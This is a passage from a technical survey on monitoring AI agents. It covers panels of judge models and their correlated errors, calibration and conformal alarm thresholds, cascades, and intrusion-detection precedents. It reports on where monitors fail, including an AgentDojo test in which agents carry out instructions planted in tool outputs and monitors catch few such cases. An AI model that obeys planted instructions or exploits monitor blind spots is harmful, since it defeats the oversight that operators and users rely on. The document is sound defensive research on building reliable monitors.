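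The judges might make the same mistakes because some items are hard. Kohli tested this by grouping the items by how much people disagreed about them. Difficulty for people explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's 72% accuracy and the roughly 94% that independent judges would have reached by majority vote. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong on about one item in 11, compared with about one in 10,000 for nine independent judges.

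Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a similar loss when judges had to pick the better of two responses. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were far more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors were more strongly correlated than the small models' errors. The correlation was 0.56, which made the three equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

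Hossain and colleagues caution that this effective number describes lost information and doesn't predict the accuracy of a vote. Neither study separates healthy from failing runs, so an operator can't use the correlations to work out how often judges would raise the same false alarms or miss the same failures.

### Agreement among 24 monitors

In the single-author preprint *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, Jha (2026) tested 24 open-weight models as monitors of short programs, some of which contained deliberate faults. The models had 0.36 to 32 billion parameters and came from nine lineages, or groups of models that share the same original training. The main test set had 172 faulty programs and 1,203 sound ones.

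Jha measures each monitor's skill by *partial AUROC*, the average detection rate as the false-alarm rate goes from 0 to 10%. A random monitor scores 0.05, and the 24 monitors ranged from 0.028 to 0.803. Unlike full AUROC, partial AUROC covers only the stricter thresholds, but a 10% false-alarm rate would still mean about 10,000 false alarms a day in the running example.

Agreement between two monitors is the correlation between their scores on faulty programs only. Better monitors agreed more with the rest of the pool. The *Spearman correlation* between skill and average agreement was 0.84, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly. A weak monitor might agree less simply because its scores are mostly noise, but the correlation was still 0.68 after Jha removed the monitors that performed no better than chance.

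Low agreement between monitors can be a bad sign. Two random number generators would agree only by chance, and combining them would catch nothing useful.

#### Shared detectability and individual error

Jha splits agreement into two parts. Let $s_m(i)$ be the standardised score that monitor $m$ gives to faulty program $i$:

$$s_m(i) = \lambda_m\, d(i) + e_m(i)$$

Here $d(i)$ is how easy the fault is to detect in general, $\lambda_m$ is how closely the monitor's scores follow that, and $e_m(i)$ is the monitor's individual error. If $d$ has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to the errors, the agreement between monitors $m$ and $n$ is

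$$\operatorname{corr}(s_m,s_n) = \lambda_m\lambda_n + \operatorname{cov}(e_m,e_n)$$

The first term is the signal part and the second is the error part. Two monitors that each have $\lambda = 0.5$ and share an error covariance of 0.05 have an agreement of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. Two others with $\lambda = 0.2$ and an error covariance of 0.26 have the same agreement (0.04 + 0.26), although their scores depend much less on how detectable the fault is.

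To estimate detectability, $d(i)$, Jha averages the scores of all monitors except the two being compared. Across the 276 pairs, the signal part rose with the pair's skill (Spearman 0.53), while the error part was almost unrelated to it (−0.01). The method needs some competent monitors in the average. When Jha estimated detectability using only the weaker half of the pool, the signal part fell as skill rose.

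People who build panels often choose members with low agreement, hoping that they will complement each other. Jha tested this by averaging each pair's scores and subtracting the better member's partial AUROC from the result. The correlations with this gain were:

| Part of agreement | Spearman correlation with the panel's gain |
|---|---:|
| Signal | −0.25 |
| Error | +0.26 |
| Total | +0.05 |

The two parts nearly cancel, so total agreement predicts almost nothing about whether a panel will beat its better member. This pattern appeared in seven of eight evaluations, but the evaluations aren't independent because they share monitors and some data.

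The positive sign for error seems odd, because shared errors should hurt a panel. Jha gives no causal explanation, since both the signal and error parts are confounded with the skill and similarity of the two monitors. Much of the effect may come from measuring gain against the pair's better member. A pair with a strong signal part usually contains a good monitor, and averaging its scores with a weaker partner's can easily make them worse. A pair with similar errors behaves more like two copies of one monitor, so averaging changes little. The average pair in this pool scored below its better member, so a pair with a gain near zero ranks high.

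### Different lineages and a result that disappeared

Jha found no clear benefit from pairing monitors from different developers, which might be expected to make more independent errors. Among partners of similar skill for the same monitor, choosing one from another lineage changed partial AUROC by −0.008, well within what chance could produce. The test could have missed a small benefit because most lineages had only a few members.

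In an earlier pool of 22 monitors, lineage seemed to affect agreement. Pairs from the same lineage agreed more than other pairs, by 0.104, and randomly reassigning the lineage labels produced a gap that large only 3.7% of the time. Jha then added two monitors, chosen before their scores were known. The gap shrank to 0.064, and random labels produced a gap that large 18% of the time.

Agreement within lineages fell only slightly, from 0.247 to 0.232. Agreement across lineages rose from 0.142 to 0.168, largely because one of the new monitors was competent and came from a lineage that had previously contained only weak ones. Competent monitors agree with each other, so the original gap between within-lineage and cross-lineage agreement partly reflected which lineages happened to contain competent monitors.

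The test also has to treat the monitors, not the pairs, as the independent units, because each monitor appears in 23 of the 276 pairs and one unusual model can affect many results. When Jha resampled pairs as if they were independent, the small effect of lineage on detection looked statistically significant.

Other studies also find that models from different companies make correlated errors. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.42 between leading judges from different providers, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini judges. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked models to estimate unfamiliar quantities and found an average error correlation of 0.83 between models, or about 0.65 with methods less sensitive to extreme values. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than others. Model family may still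 matter for some tasks, but an operator can't assume that monitors from three different companies will make independent errors.

### The best member or an ordinary member

Whether a panel seems to help depends on what one compares it with. Jha gave one model, Qwen3-8B, six different prompts and treated each version as a separate monitor:

| Monitor | Partial AUROC |
|---|---:|
| Baseline prompt | 0.149 |
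| Best prompt | 0.228 |
| Best panel of prompts | 0.226 |

The panel is 52% better than the baseline prompt but slightly worse than the best prompt. This helps reconcile Jha's results with an earlier study by Koran and colleagues, which supplied the data. Jha reports that 94.6% of their varied five-member panels, all built on GPT-4.1-mini, beat a single call to the larger GPT-4.1 at about the same cost. That comparison shows that a panel can be good value, but not that it beats its own best member.

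Kohli notes that an earlier study that favoured panels compared them with the average judge. Kohli's panel scored 77.7% on a second dataset, where the best single judge scored 84.2%, and 88.7% on a third, where the best single judge scored 91.2%.

When another language model combines the answers, the measured gain can depend on the baseline. In *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?*, Kim (2026) gave such a model two candidate answers from different models. Its accuracy was 9.3 percentage points higher than when it saw one answer twice, but only 1.0 point higher than when it saw that answer once. It was 3.0 points lower than when it saw no candidate answers. The 1.0-point and 3.0-point differences could both be due to chance.

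As with Dubey's fused score, the best member is the relevant comparison only if the operator has labelled failures. Otherwise, an ordinary member is a fairer comparison. Even with labels, choosing the best member on the same data used to judge the panel gives that member an unfair advantage. In a separate audit, *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026), three-model majority votes beat their best member in 10% of combinations. This rose to 19% when Kim chose the best member on half of the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half.

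Jha ran this kind of fair test on a second set of programs. The selection rule scored each possible panel by its members' skill minus a penalty $w$ times their agreement, with these results on the new programs:

| Choice | Partial AUROC |
|---|---:|
| Single monitor with the highest validation skill | 0.733 |
| Three monitors, $w$ from 0 to 1 | 0.723 |
| Four monitors, $w$ from 0 to 0.5 | 0.676 |
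| Three monitors, $w = 4$ | 0.440 |
| Three monitors, lowest agreement only | 0.068 |

The single monitor's lead of 0.010 over the best three-member panel is too small to show that one monitor is generally better. But the panel uses three times as many model calls and shows no benefit. Choosing members purely for low agreement makes a panel much worse, because it selects monitors that hardly detect anything.

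### Shared failures and measures of diversity

The same confusion between diversity and weakness occurs in research on combining language models for other tasks. Kim audited 31,900 combinations of two to four models from a pool of 30. One measure, which Kim calls strict diversity, is the share of questions that at least one model in a pair gets wrong. Two models with 60% accuracy must score at least 40%, while two with 90% accuracy can't score above 20%. In three-model combinations, strict diversity had a Spearman correlation of 0.99 with the members' average error rate, so choosing the most "diverse" combination mostly meant choosing weak models.

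After adjusting for accuracy, Kim found that combinations with more shared errors gained less from voting (Spearman −0.43). This has the opposite sign to Jha's error part, but Kim counts questions that both models get wrong, while Jha's error part measures how graded scores move together after detectability is removed.

Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, explains more directly how a weaker partner can help or harm. Let $r$ be the share of questions that only the weaker model gets right, which it could rescue, and $d$ the share that only the stronger model gets right, which it could damage. If $\Delta$ is the difference in their accuracies, then

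$$d = r + \Delta, \qquad \text{gain} \approx \alpha r - \gamma d$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of possible rescues that the vote achieves and $\gamma$ is the share of possible damage that it causes. Since the stronger model always has more right answers to lose than the weaker one can supply, a vote has to rescue at a higher rate than it damages.

In one of Ali's tests, agents used tools to investigate digital evidence and answer 98 questions. The best model scored 31.1% and its partner 22.4%. Only the partner was right on 2.6% of the answers, and only the best model was right on 11.3%. To avoid lowering accuracy, the vote had to switch to the partner's answer at a rate at least 4.4 times as high in the first group as in the second. With 40% of the vote, the partner lowered accuracy by 0.5 percentage points. With a much smaller weight, at which it mainly broke ties, it raised accuracy by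 1.5 points, but that gain came from two questions.

The ordinary correlation between two models' right and wrong answers explained at most 9% of the variation in gain on any of Ali's three datasets. Ali's adjusted version, which measures how close the models' overlap is to the maximum their accuracies allow, explained 67% on one dataset but only 18% and 8% on the others, so neither measure is a dependable way to choose a panel.

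#### Why pairwise correlations are not enough

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, studies questions that every model in a panel gets wrong. No vote or selection among the models' answers can be right on these questions, so their share limits the panel's accuracy. Chen proves that correlations between pairs of models can't determine this share when the panel has three or more models.

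A small invented case shows why. Three models each get half of 1,000 questions wrong, and every pair has an error correlation of zero:

| Models that are wrong | Case A | Case B |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 250 | 0 |
| Exactly one | 0 | 750 |
| Exactly two | 750 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 250 |

In case A, at least one model is right on every question, but the majority is right on only 250. In case B, all three models are wrong on 250 questions, but the majority is right on the other 750. Someone who saw only the accuracies and pairwise correlations could not tell these panels apart.

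Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. The count is small, but the gap suggests that pairwise correlations can understate how often a whole panel fails together.

Even when models rarely all fail on the same question, a majority vote can do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best model, because models that were wrong usually picked the same wrong answer. Getting close to 98.4% would require knowing which model to trust on each question, and Chen's attempts to train software to predict this captured at most 9% of the possible gain.

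The ceiling applies to panels that choose among their members' answers. A panel that combines graded scores can exceed it, because two scores just below their separate thresholds can still trigger an alarm when added together.

### When a panel helps

Panels can bring large gains when their members are weak. Jha reports that Koran and colleagues raised partial AUROC from 0.162 to 0.553 by combining monitors built on their weakest base model, but that their panels did not consistently beat a much stronger single monitor, which scored 0.783. In Jha's pool, weak panels also lost the least relative to their best member, with a loss of 0.013 for pairs in the lowest quarter by skill and 0.175 for pairs in the highest. Part of that difference is automatic, since a stronger best member is harder to beat.

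Combining models of similar accuracy can also improve a panel. Chen compared three answers from different models of similar accuracy with three answers from the best of those models. The mixed panel scored 2.7 percentage points higher on average and did better in all 60 splits of the data. In Ali, giving the two most accurate models equal votes raised accuracy on science questions from 69.0% to 70.8%. These gains are modest but could be worthwhile if missing a failure has serious consequences.

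Mixing strong and weak judges gave less consistent results. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small ones, which roughly doubled the effective number of independent judges. On a safety dataset, the mixed panel had the highest accuracy of any panel they tried, at 71.3%. On another dataset it scored 91.5%, below the 93.3% scored by the three leading models from different companies.

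The best monitor for one kind of judgement may not be the best for another. *AURA-Eval* (2026) tested judges on records of agent behaviour. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate on two kinds of judgement, and Claude Opus 4.6 on a third, the safety of the agent's actions. Labels on which the whole panel agreed were 97.7% reliable. An operator could use unanimous ratings to classify easy cases and send contested ones to a person, but would have to measure that reliability again for each new task.

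The strongest practical reason to use a panel is that a single monitor is a single point of failure. If the provider changes the model, or a new kind of failure appears that the monitor can't detect, the operator may miss every instance of a failure without knowing it. Suppose the best monitor catches none of a new type of failure and a weaker one catches half. Letting the weaker monitor raise alarms on its own would catch that half, but would also add false alarms. The best monitor alone could easily score higher on a test of average accuracy, because the new failure is rare or absent in the test.

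This protection depends on the second monitor missing different faults from the first. In Jha's study, competent monitors' scores on faulty programs had an average correlation of 0.58 even when the monitors came from different lineages. A monitor that uses different evidence may protect better than another language model reading the same text. Dubey's judge and telemetry monitor, for example, missed different kinds of fault.

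## Experiments on calibration and alarm thresholds

Partial AUROC and most of the other scores for panels measure how well a monitor ranks runs. An operator who acts on a monitor also needs its probabilities to be right or its false alarms to stay within a budget, and a good ranking doesn't guarantee either.

A monitor can have any one of these properties without the others. Halving every probability that a calibrated monitor reports preserves the ranking but makes the probabilities wrong. A monitor that reports 0.02% for every run in the running example is perfectly calibrated but can't tell any two runs apart. A monitor that outputs random scores can have a false-alarm rate of 1%, but it then catches only 1% of failures.

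### Expected calibration error

*Expected calibration error* measures how far stated probabilities lie from observed frequencies. The researcher sorts the runs into bins by stated probability and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the runs:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\bar p_b - f_b\bigr|$$

Here bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $n$ runs, $\bar p_b$ is the average probability the monitor gave them, and $f_b$ is the share that failed. An invented test of 100 runs might look like this:

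| Stated probability | Runs | Failing | Observed share | Gap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 60 | 12 | 20% | 10 points |
| 50% | 30 | 12 | 40% | 10 points |
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 20 points |

The error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.11.

Expected calibration error weights each gap between predicted and observed rates by the share of runs it covers, so it can hide large errors about rare events. Suppose the single monitor in the running example reports a 90% chance of failure with each alarm and 0% otherwise. Only 1.8% of its alarms are genuine, so its estimate is 88 percentage points too high whenever it fires. Because alarms make up only about 1% of runs, the expected calibration error is still just 0.009, which looks excellent. For a rare failure, the gap among the alarms alone is much more informative.

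### A better ranking with worse probabilities

Adding signals can improve the ranking and make the probabilities worse, as Mishra, Sharma and Kumar found in *Confidence Without Cause* (2026). Their study concerns physics questions, not agents. They wrote sets of four questions that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the floor area of a laboratory. They called a set sensitive if changing the detail cut the probability that a language model gave to the correct answer by about 39% or more. Several predictors then tried to identify the sensitive sets, which were 70 of the 135 in the test:

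| Predictor | AUROC | Calibration error | Sensitive sets missed at 10% false alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Token uncertainty | 0.727 | 0.091 | 64% |
| Nine measurements, including token uncertainty | 0.705 | 0.106 | 86% |
| Internal activations | 0.760 | 0.104 | 71% |
| Nine measurements and activations | 0.772 | 0.171 | 71% |

The largest combination, which used nine measurements, had the highest AUROC but also the highest calibration error. At a fixed false-alarm rate, it missed more cases in every column than token uncertainty, one of the nine, did alone.

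With only 135 cases spread over ten bins, chance would give a perfectly calibrated predictor an error of about 0.08, so the three lower values hardly differ. The 0.171 stands out more clearly. Overfitting is one possible cause, since the activations supply 3,584 numbers per question. Adding activations to the nine measurements raised AUROC by 0.067, but this lead is also uncertain, with a plausible range from just below zero to 0.137.

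Recalibration on labelled cases could correct the probabilities by fitting a curve that changes their values but not their order. Because the order stays the same, recalibration could not reduce the share of sensitive sets that the combination missed.

Mishra and colleagues also found that an AUROC can hide differences between kinds of input. A version of their activation probe had an AUROC of 0.820 across 15 new sets, but only 0.667 and 0.688 within the two kinds of question that made up those sets. The probe gave one kind higher scores throughout, and that kind also had a larger share of sensitive sets (8 of 10, compared with 2 of 5). Much of the probe's apparent ability to detect sensitive sets therefore came from telling the two kinds of question apart.

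### Conformal calibration step by step

An operator who doesn't trust the probabilities can still aim for a fixed false-alarm rate $\alpha$. *Conformal calibration* sets the threshold from healthy runs:

1. Collect $n$ healthy runs that played no part in building the monitor.
2. Give each run one score, its most suspicious reading at any step.
3. Find the largest whole number $k$ for which $(k+1)/(n+1) \le \alpha$.
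4. Set the threshold at the $(k+1)$th highest score, and raise an alarm when a new run exceeds it.

With 500 healthy runs and a target of 1%, $k$ is 4 and the threshold is the fifth-highest score. If a new healthy run comes from the same source as the other 500, it is equally likely to take any of the 501 ranks. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks among the top five, which has a probability of 5/501, just under 1%.

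The argument depends only on the ranks of the scores, so the scores can follow any distribution and the signals behind them can depend on each other in any way. An operator can therefore calibrate a fused score like any other score, as long as they fix the fusion rule before step 1.

The 1% false-alarm rate is an average over the samples of 500 runs that an operator might draw. About one operator in twenty would draw a sample that leads to a true rate above 1.8%. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most 1%, the operator has to set the threshold at the second-highest score instead of the fifth-highest. This lowers the average false-alarm rate to 0.4%, but the alarm then catches fewer failures.

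The strict version can't set any threshold if there are too few healthy runs. If a threshold's true false-alarm rate is $\alpha$, the chance that all $n$ independent healthy runs stay below it is $(1-\alpha)^n$, which must be 5% or less. A target rate of 5% therefore requires 59 healthy runs, and a target of 1% requires 299. Half of the running example's alarms would be genuine at a rate of 0.018%, which requires about 16,600 runs.

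#### One signal with one threshold

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on mathematical solutions and on conversations in which people tried to obtain harmful answers. Another model scored the text as it was generated, and an alarm was raised when the score crossed a single threshold. The paper compared this with the more complex method from *E-valuator*, which learns how the scores are distributed at each step.

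The single threshold kept false alarms within its target. One of the two versions of the elaborate method exceeded its false-alarm target on one model, at the 5% and 10% targets. On the mathematical problems, the elaborate method caught more wrong solutions but much later than the single threshold, which flagged them after about half of the text.

The quality of the signal mattered a great deal. With false alarms at about 30%, a verifier trained to check mathematical steps caught over 90% of wrong solutions, while a monitor using the token probabilities of the model that wrote them caught about 50%. Calibration made the false-alarm rate equally reliable for both monitors but did not help the weaker one catch more wrong solutions. Schirmer and colleagues conclude that calibrating one threshold on one signal is simple and effective, and they leave combining several signals to future work. A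 30% false-alarm rate would be far too high for the running example, where it would mean 30,000 false alarms a day.

### From good rankings to usable alarms

Gao applied the strict kind of threshold to four prediction tasks. Two concern language models in general: recognising high-stakes messages and predicting whether a model will refuse a request. The other two concern agents. In AgentDojo, a test environment for hijacking, the monitor predicts whether an agent will carry out an instruction planted in a tool's output. In ST-WebAgentBench, it predicts whether a web-browsing agent will fail at its task.

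For each task, Gao compared a monitor that used the visible text, one that used activations, and one that fused the two. Each had a threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate and another for 10%, fixed before the test. Gao required a detection rate of at least 80% at both. The fused monitors did as follows:

| Task | AUROC | Caught, 5% target | Caught, 10% target | Actual false alarms, 10% target |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
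| High-stakes messages | 0.957 | 64% | 74% | 2.3% |
| Refusals | 0.935 | 72% | 78% | 9.1% |
| Hijacked agent | 0.799 | 3% | 58% | 20.0% |
| Browser agent | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |

None of them met the requirement. The gain from fusion varied widely. On high-stakes messages, fusion raised AUROC only from 0.945 for the better single monitor to 0.957, but it raised detection at the 5% target from 50% to 64%. On refusals, the fused monitor caught as many cases at that target as activations alone, with slightly more false alarms. On the hijacked agent, it caught 1 of 38 cases, while each single monitor caught 2.

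#### Where the agent monitors failed

For the hijacking task, Gao ran the same agent ten times on each case. A case counted as a false alarm if the monitor fired on any harmless run, and as a detection if it fired on any harmful run. Some cases had both harmless and harmful runs.

The calibration used 100 cases with harmless attempts, which was enough for both targets. Even so, the activation monitor with a 10% target raised false alarms in 14 of 75 test cases, or 18.7%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, a result at least that bad would have had about a 0.2% chance. Dubey's threshold failed when the model behind the agent changed, but here only the users' tasks were new.

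Another activation monitor, which averaged over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 harmful cases at the 5% target. The AUROC alone would lead a reader to expect a useful alarm, although the two figures aren't directly comparable because the AUROC is calculated over single attempts and the detection rate over cases.

The number of attempts per case also changed the results. In a later analysis, Gao recalibrated the text monitor for different numbers of attempts. At the 5% target, it caught 36% of harmful cases with one attempt and 5% with ten. Each extra harmless attempt is another chance for a high score, so the threshold has to rise. An operator whose agent retries failed tasks therefore can't use a detection rate from a test that allowed only one attempt.

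On the browser task, Gao had only 23 independent groups of healthy runs for calibration, fewer than the 29 that a 10% target requires. The procedure therefore set no threshold, so the monitor never fired. Gao warns against reading the resulting false-alarm rate of zero as a success.

An exploratory test on refusals shows that the monitor with the highest AUROC may not be the best choice. Gao retrained the activation monitor with a focus on false-alarm rates up to 10%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% false-alarm target rose from 78% to 81% and false alarms fell. A similar attempt for the 5% target lowered detection from 72% to 57%.

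A single author produced these results, and both agent tests used one fairly small model. The hijacking test had 38 harmful cases, short of the minimum of 40 that Gao had set, so its rates are imprecise. The four tasks show that an alarm can fail despite a respectable AUROC when there are too few healthy runs, the highest scores overlap too much, or the work changes. They can't show how often activation monitors fail in general, and Gao doesn't claim that they do.

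### One threshold for different kinds of input

A false-alarm rate is an average, so it can hide large differences between kinds of work. In Gao's hijacking test, the text monitor raised false alarms in 2.7% of cases overall but in 14.3% of cases involving the messaging tool Slack. All its correct alarms at that threshold also came from Slack cases.

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur et al., 2026) measured this effect on a much larger scale. Its anomaly detector groups the activations from safe responses into clusters and scores a new response by its distance from the centre of the nearest cluster. On LLaMA3-8B, a single threshold flagged 5% of safe responses overall. Among the 98 clusters with at least ten safe responses, it flagged none of the safe responses in 71 and more than half of them in 7.

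The same score thus meant different things in different clusters. The badly scanned invoices described earlier would form a cluster like those seven.

Chen and colleagues corrected for this with a separate adjustment in each cluster. If $s$ is the original score of a response in cluster $c$, the new score is

$$g = a_c\, s + b_c$$

with coefficients fitted to labelled examples. Using the same two coefficients everywhere, with $a$ positive, would leave the ranking unchanged. Letting them vary allows a response in one cluster to overtake a response in another.

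When the test included harmless material of a kind that the detector had never seen, AUROC across six models ranged from 0.265 to 0.750 without the correction and from 0.962 to 0.986 with it. Without the correction, therefore, new harmless topics looked more unusual than harmful responses did on some models.

The adjustment needs many labelled examples, even though Chen and colleagues used only 1% of the unsafe examples and 1% of the new harmless ones. A single cluster on LLaMA3-8B held 60,372 unsafe examples, so 1% of that cluster alone is about 600. In the running example, an operator would have to find every failing run for a month to collect that many. The adjustment also learns which clusters tend to contain harm. In these tests, unsafe and new harmless examples fell mostly into different clusters, but if a new attack fell among the harmless examples, the adjustment could lower the attack's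 score.

An operator could instead set a conformal threshold for each kind of work, using only healthy runs. For a 5% false-alarm target with 95% confidence, each kind of work needs 59 runs of its own, or about 5,800 runs for 98 kinds. The 95% confidence applies to each threshold separately, so a few of the 98 would probably still exceed the target.

### Two calibrated alarms joined by "or"

*ReAP* calibrates its two robot monitors separately. It sets each monitor's threshold from successful runs, using the same target rate for both, and the system raises an alarm if either monitor crosses its threshold.

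The false-alarm target for each branch doesn't hold for the joined alarm. By the union bound, two branches with 5% targets can together produce false alarms in up to 10% of successful runs. With 25% targets, the loosest in the tests, that rises to as much as 50%.

The tests covered four combinations of robot software and tasks, and joining the branches gave earlier warnings in all of them. *Balanced accuracy*, the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without an alarm, rose in three. In the fourth, the extra false alarms outweighed the extra detections, and balanced accuracy was 0.785, slightly below the 0.795 and 0.792 of the separate branches. This difference is within the variation between repeated tests, but its direction fits the risk described by the union bound.

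Thresholds that vary over time raise the same problem within a single branch. The tests included some thresholds set separately for each moment or stage and others set as a band for the whole run. Setting them separately limits false alarms at each moment but not over the whole run.

Calibrating the event that triggers the final alarm solves both problems. The engineer puts the two scores on a common scale, records the highest value either reaches during each successful run, and applies the conformal steps to those values.

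### Cascades

In a *cascade*, a monitor that needs little compute selects which cases to pass to one that needs more, as in Dubey's scheme for calling the judge model less often. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, built a cascade for the high-stakes messages that Gao later used. Their probe used about a millionth of the compute of a language-model monitor of similar accuracy. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%.

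The cascade ranks all messages by probe score and sends a chosen share of them, the ones closest to the median, to the language model. It averages the two scores for these messages and keeps the probe's score for the rest. McKenzie and colleagues used the median because the probe's probabilities were imperfectly calibrated, so a score of 0.5 didn't reliably mark the uncertain cases. For a given amount of computing, the cascade did better than either monitor alone. Even language models weaker than the probe improved the result, which suggests that the two kinds of monitor make different mistakes.

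Scores near the median mark the uncertain cases only because half of the test messages were high-stakes. When failures are rare, the median run is clearly healthy. Suppose the first monitor in the running example produces the bell-curve scores used earlier, and the operator can send a tenth of all runs to a judge. The tenth with the highest scores would include 19.8 of each day's 20 failing runs, while the tenth closest to the median would include about one failing run a year. McKenzie and colleagues also tried sending the most extreme scores and found that sending those near the median gave more consistent results, but a service with rare failures would need to send the highest scores.

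#### How selection changes the judge's error rates

A cascade also changes what the judge's output means, because the judge sees only the runs that the first signal has flagged. In the running example, suppose the judge is the second signal, with a false-alarm rate of 1% across all healthy runs. Failing runs make up 1.8% of the runs it sees, compared with 0.02% of all runs. If the judge was calibrated on all traffic, it assigns a 1.8% chance of failure to each run it flags. The true chance, as calculated earlier, is 62% if the two signals raise false alarms independently and 3% if they share half of them.

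The judge's probability is too low in both cases, and no single correction fits both. If the first-stage monitor and the judge share half of the false alarms, the judge's false-alarm rate on the cases it receives is also fifty times the rate the operator measured. The more the same hard tasks mislead both the monitor and the judge, the more the cascade concentrates those tasks among the cases it sends to the judge.

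The operator can measure the judge's error rates using only forwarded runs, but these are scarce. If the first monitor forwards 1% of healthy runs, collecting 59 forwarded healthy runs takes about 5,900 healthy runs. Changing the first monitor's threshold changes which runs it forwards, so the operator has to start collecting again.

Conformal calibration of the whole cascade avoids part of this work. The operator runs healthy runs through both stages, records each run's final score, and sets one threshold on those scores. The false-alarm rate then holds for the whole cascade as long as the traffic stays the same. But the final scores still aren't on the same scale when some are averages and others come from the probe alone. Suppose the probe scores a message 0.5 and the language model scores it 0.9. Their average, 0.7, ranks below a message that the probe scored 0.75 and that was never passed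 to the language model, even if the language model is much more reliable than the probe.

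## Field evidence from computer security and deployed AI agents

Computer security teams were combining behavioural signals into single alarms long before anyone deployed an AI agent. Intrusion detection systems watch programs, users and network traffic for signs of a break-in. Because break-ins are so rare, Axelsson argued, even a fairly accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. How a system combines its evidence therefore matters a great deal, and researchers were criticising the usual method by 2003.

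### Adding anomaly scores against a threshold

Kruegel, Mutz and colleagues, in *Bayesian Event Classification for Intrusion Detection* (2003), blamed many false alarms on the way systems combined their scores. Most systems ran several anomaly models on each event, added the results and raised an alarm if the total exceeded a fixed threshold. The threshold has to be low to catch an attack that looks odd in only one respect, but then harmless events that look slightly odd in every respect also set off false alarms.

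Suppose four models each give a score from 0 to 1. An attack scores 0.95 on one model and 0.05 on the other three, for a total of 1.10. A harmless event scores 0.3 on all four, for a total of 1.20. Any threshold on the total that flags the attack also flags the harmless event. Taking the maximum score would separate these two, but it would miss attacks that show weakly in every score, as in the earlier comparison of sums and maxima.

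Kruegel and colleagues also objected that a plain total ignores how reliable each score is. They replaced it with a *Bayesian network*, a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. Two earlier intrusion detectors had used a "naive" network, which assumes that the scores are independent of each other given whether the event is an attack. Kruegel and colleagues considered this no better than a threshold on a sum. A naive network adds log likelihood ratios rather than raw scores, but it shares the sum's independence assumption.

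The system examined system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, such as to open a file. Four models assessed the text and numbers in each call, checking the length of a text string, its mix of characters, its structure, and whether a value came from a known list. The network then accounted for two things that a sum of the models' outputs leaves out.

The network first accounted for confidence in each model. A fourth value is informative if a program had always used one of three values during training, but if the training values had looked random, a new one is uninformative and the network gives that model no influence. The network also accounted for dependence between the scores. A strange mix of characters usually comes with a strange structure, so the network linked those two scores. It also linked string length to the character score, because a short string contains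 too few characters for a reliable statistical test.

Kruegel and colleagues trained the system on two attack-free weeks of records from a 1999 test network at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and tested it on the following two weeks, which contained staged attacks. Many of these attacks left no trace in system calls, so the comparison covers only attacks on four programs. When both methods caught all of these attacks, the Bayesian network raised half as many false alarms as the sum.

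The false alarms the system avoided all involved short strings, so the measured gain came from recognising when one score was unreliable, not from the link between characters and structure. The remaining false alarms came from calls whose training examples were nearly identical, which made any legitimate change look extreme. The confidence levels could not help with these because the system gives the most confidence to features that varied least in training.

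Halving false alarms without changing the underlying models is a substantial improvement, but the result comes from a small staged test on data that other researchers had already criticised. Kruegel and colleagues describe the network's output as the probability of an attack. They filled in the probability tables from their own expertise before the test and did not tune them later. The test measured detection and false alarms at different thresholds, but did not check whether nine in ten events with a stated probability of 90% were attacks.

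The tables also grow quickly. If a five-level score depends on whether the event is an attack, on a five-level confidence rating and on another five-level score, its table has 2 × 5 × 5 = 50 rows. A security expert can make sensible guesses about strings of characters, but it would be much harder to guess how often a judge model rates a healthy agent as suspicious when the agent uses uncertain wording and is working on a difficult invoice.

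### What security analysts count as a false alarm

Many organisations send their alerts to a *security operations centre*, a team of analysts who decide which need action. Yang, Iyer and Wang studied 115 million network alerts that one such centre logged from 2018 to 2022. The centre protects the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, which, according to Yang (2024), has thousands of servers and more than 17,000 users.

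That is about 79,000 alerts a day. Over the same period, the centre recorded 11 successful attacks, roughly one every four months. There were about ten million alerts for each successful attack, but this ratio is not a false-alarm rate, because one attack can set off many alerts and other alerts may concern attempts that failed. The small number of attacks limits what anyone could learn about a combined score there. Even if a score had caught all 11, its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 72%. Incident reports going back 20 years cover 227 successful attacks, but measures such as two-factor authentication have sharply reduced break-ins since 2011, so the older attacks may be a poor guide to current ones.

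For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven security operations centres, most of them in Europe. Of the 20 surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools frequently raise false alarms, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate. One survey respondent reported finding 1 real threat per 100 alerts investigated, and another reported 50 per 200.

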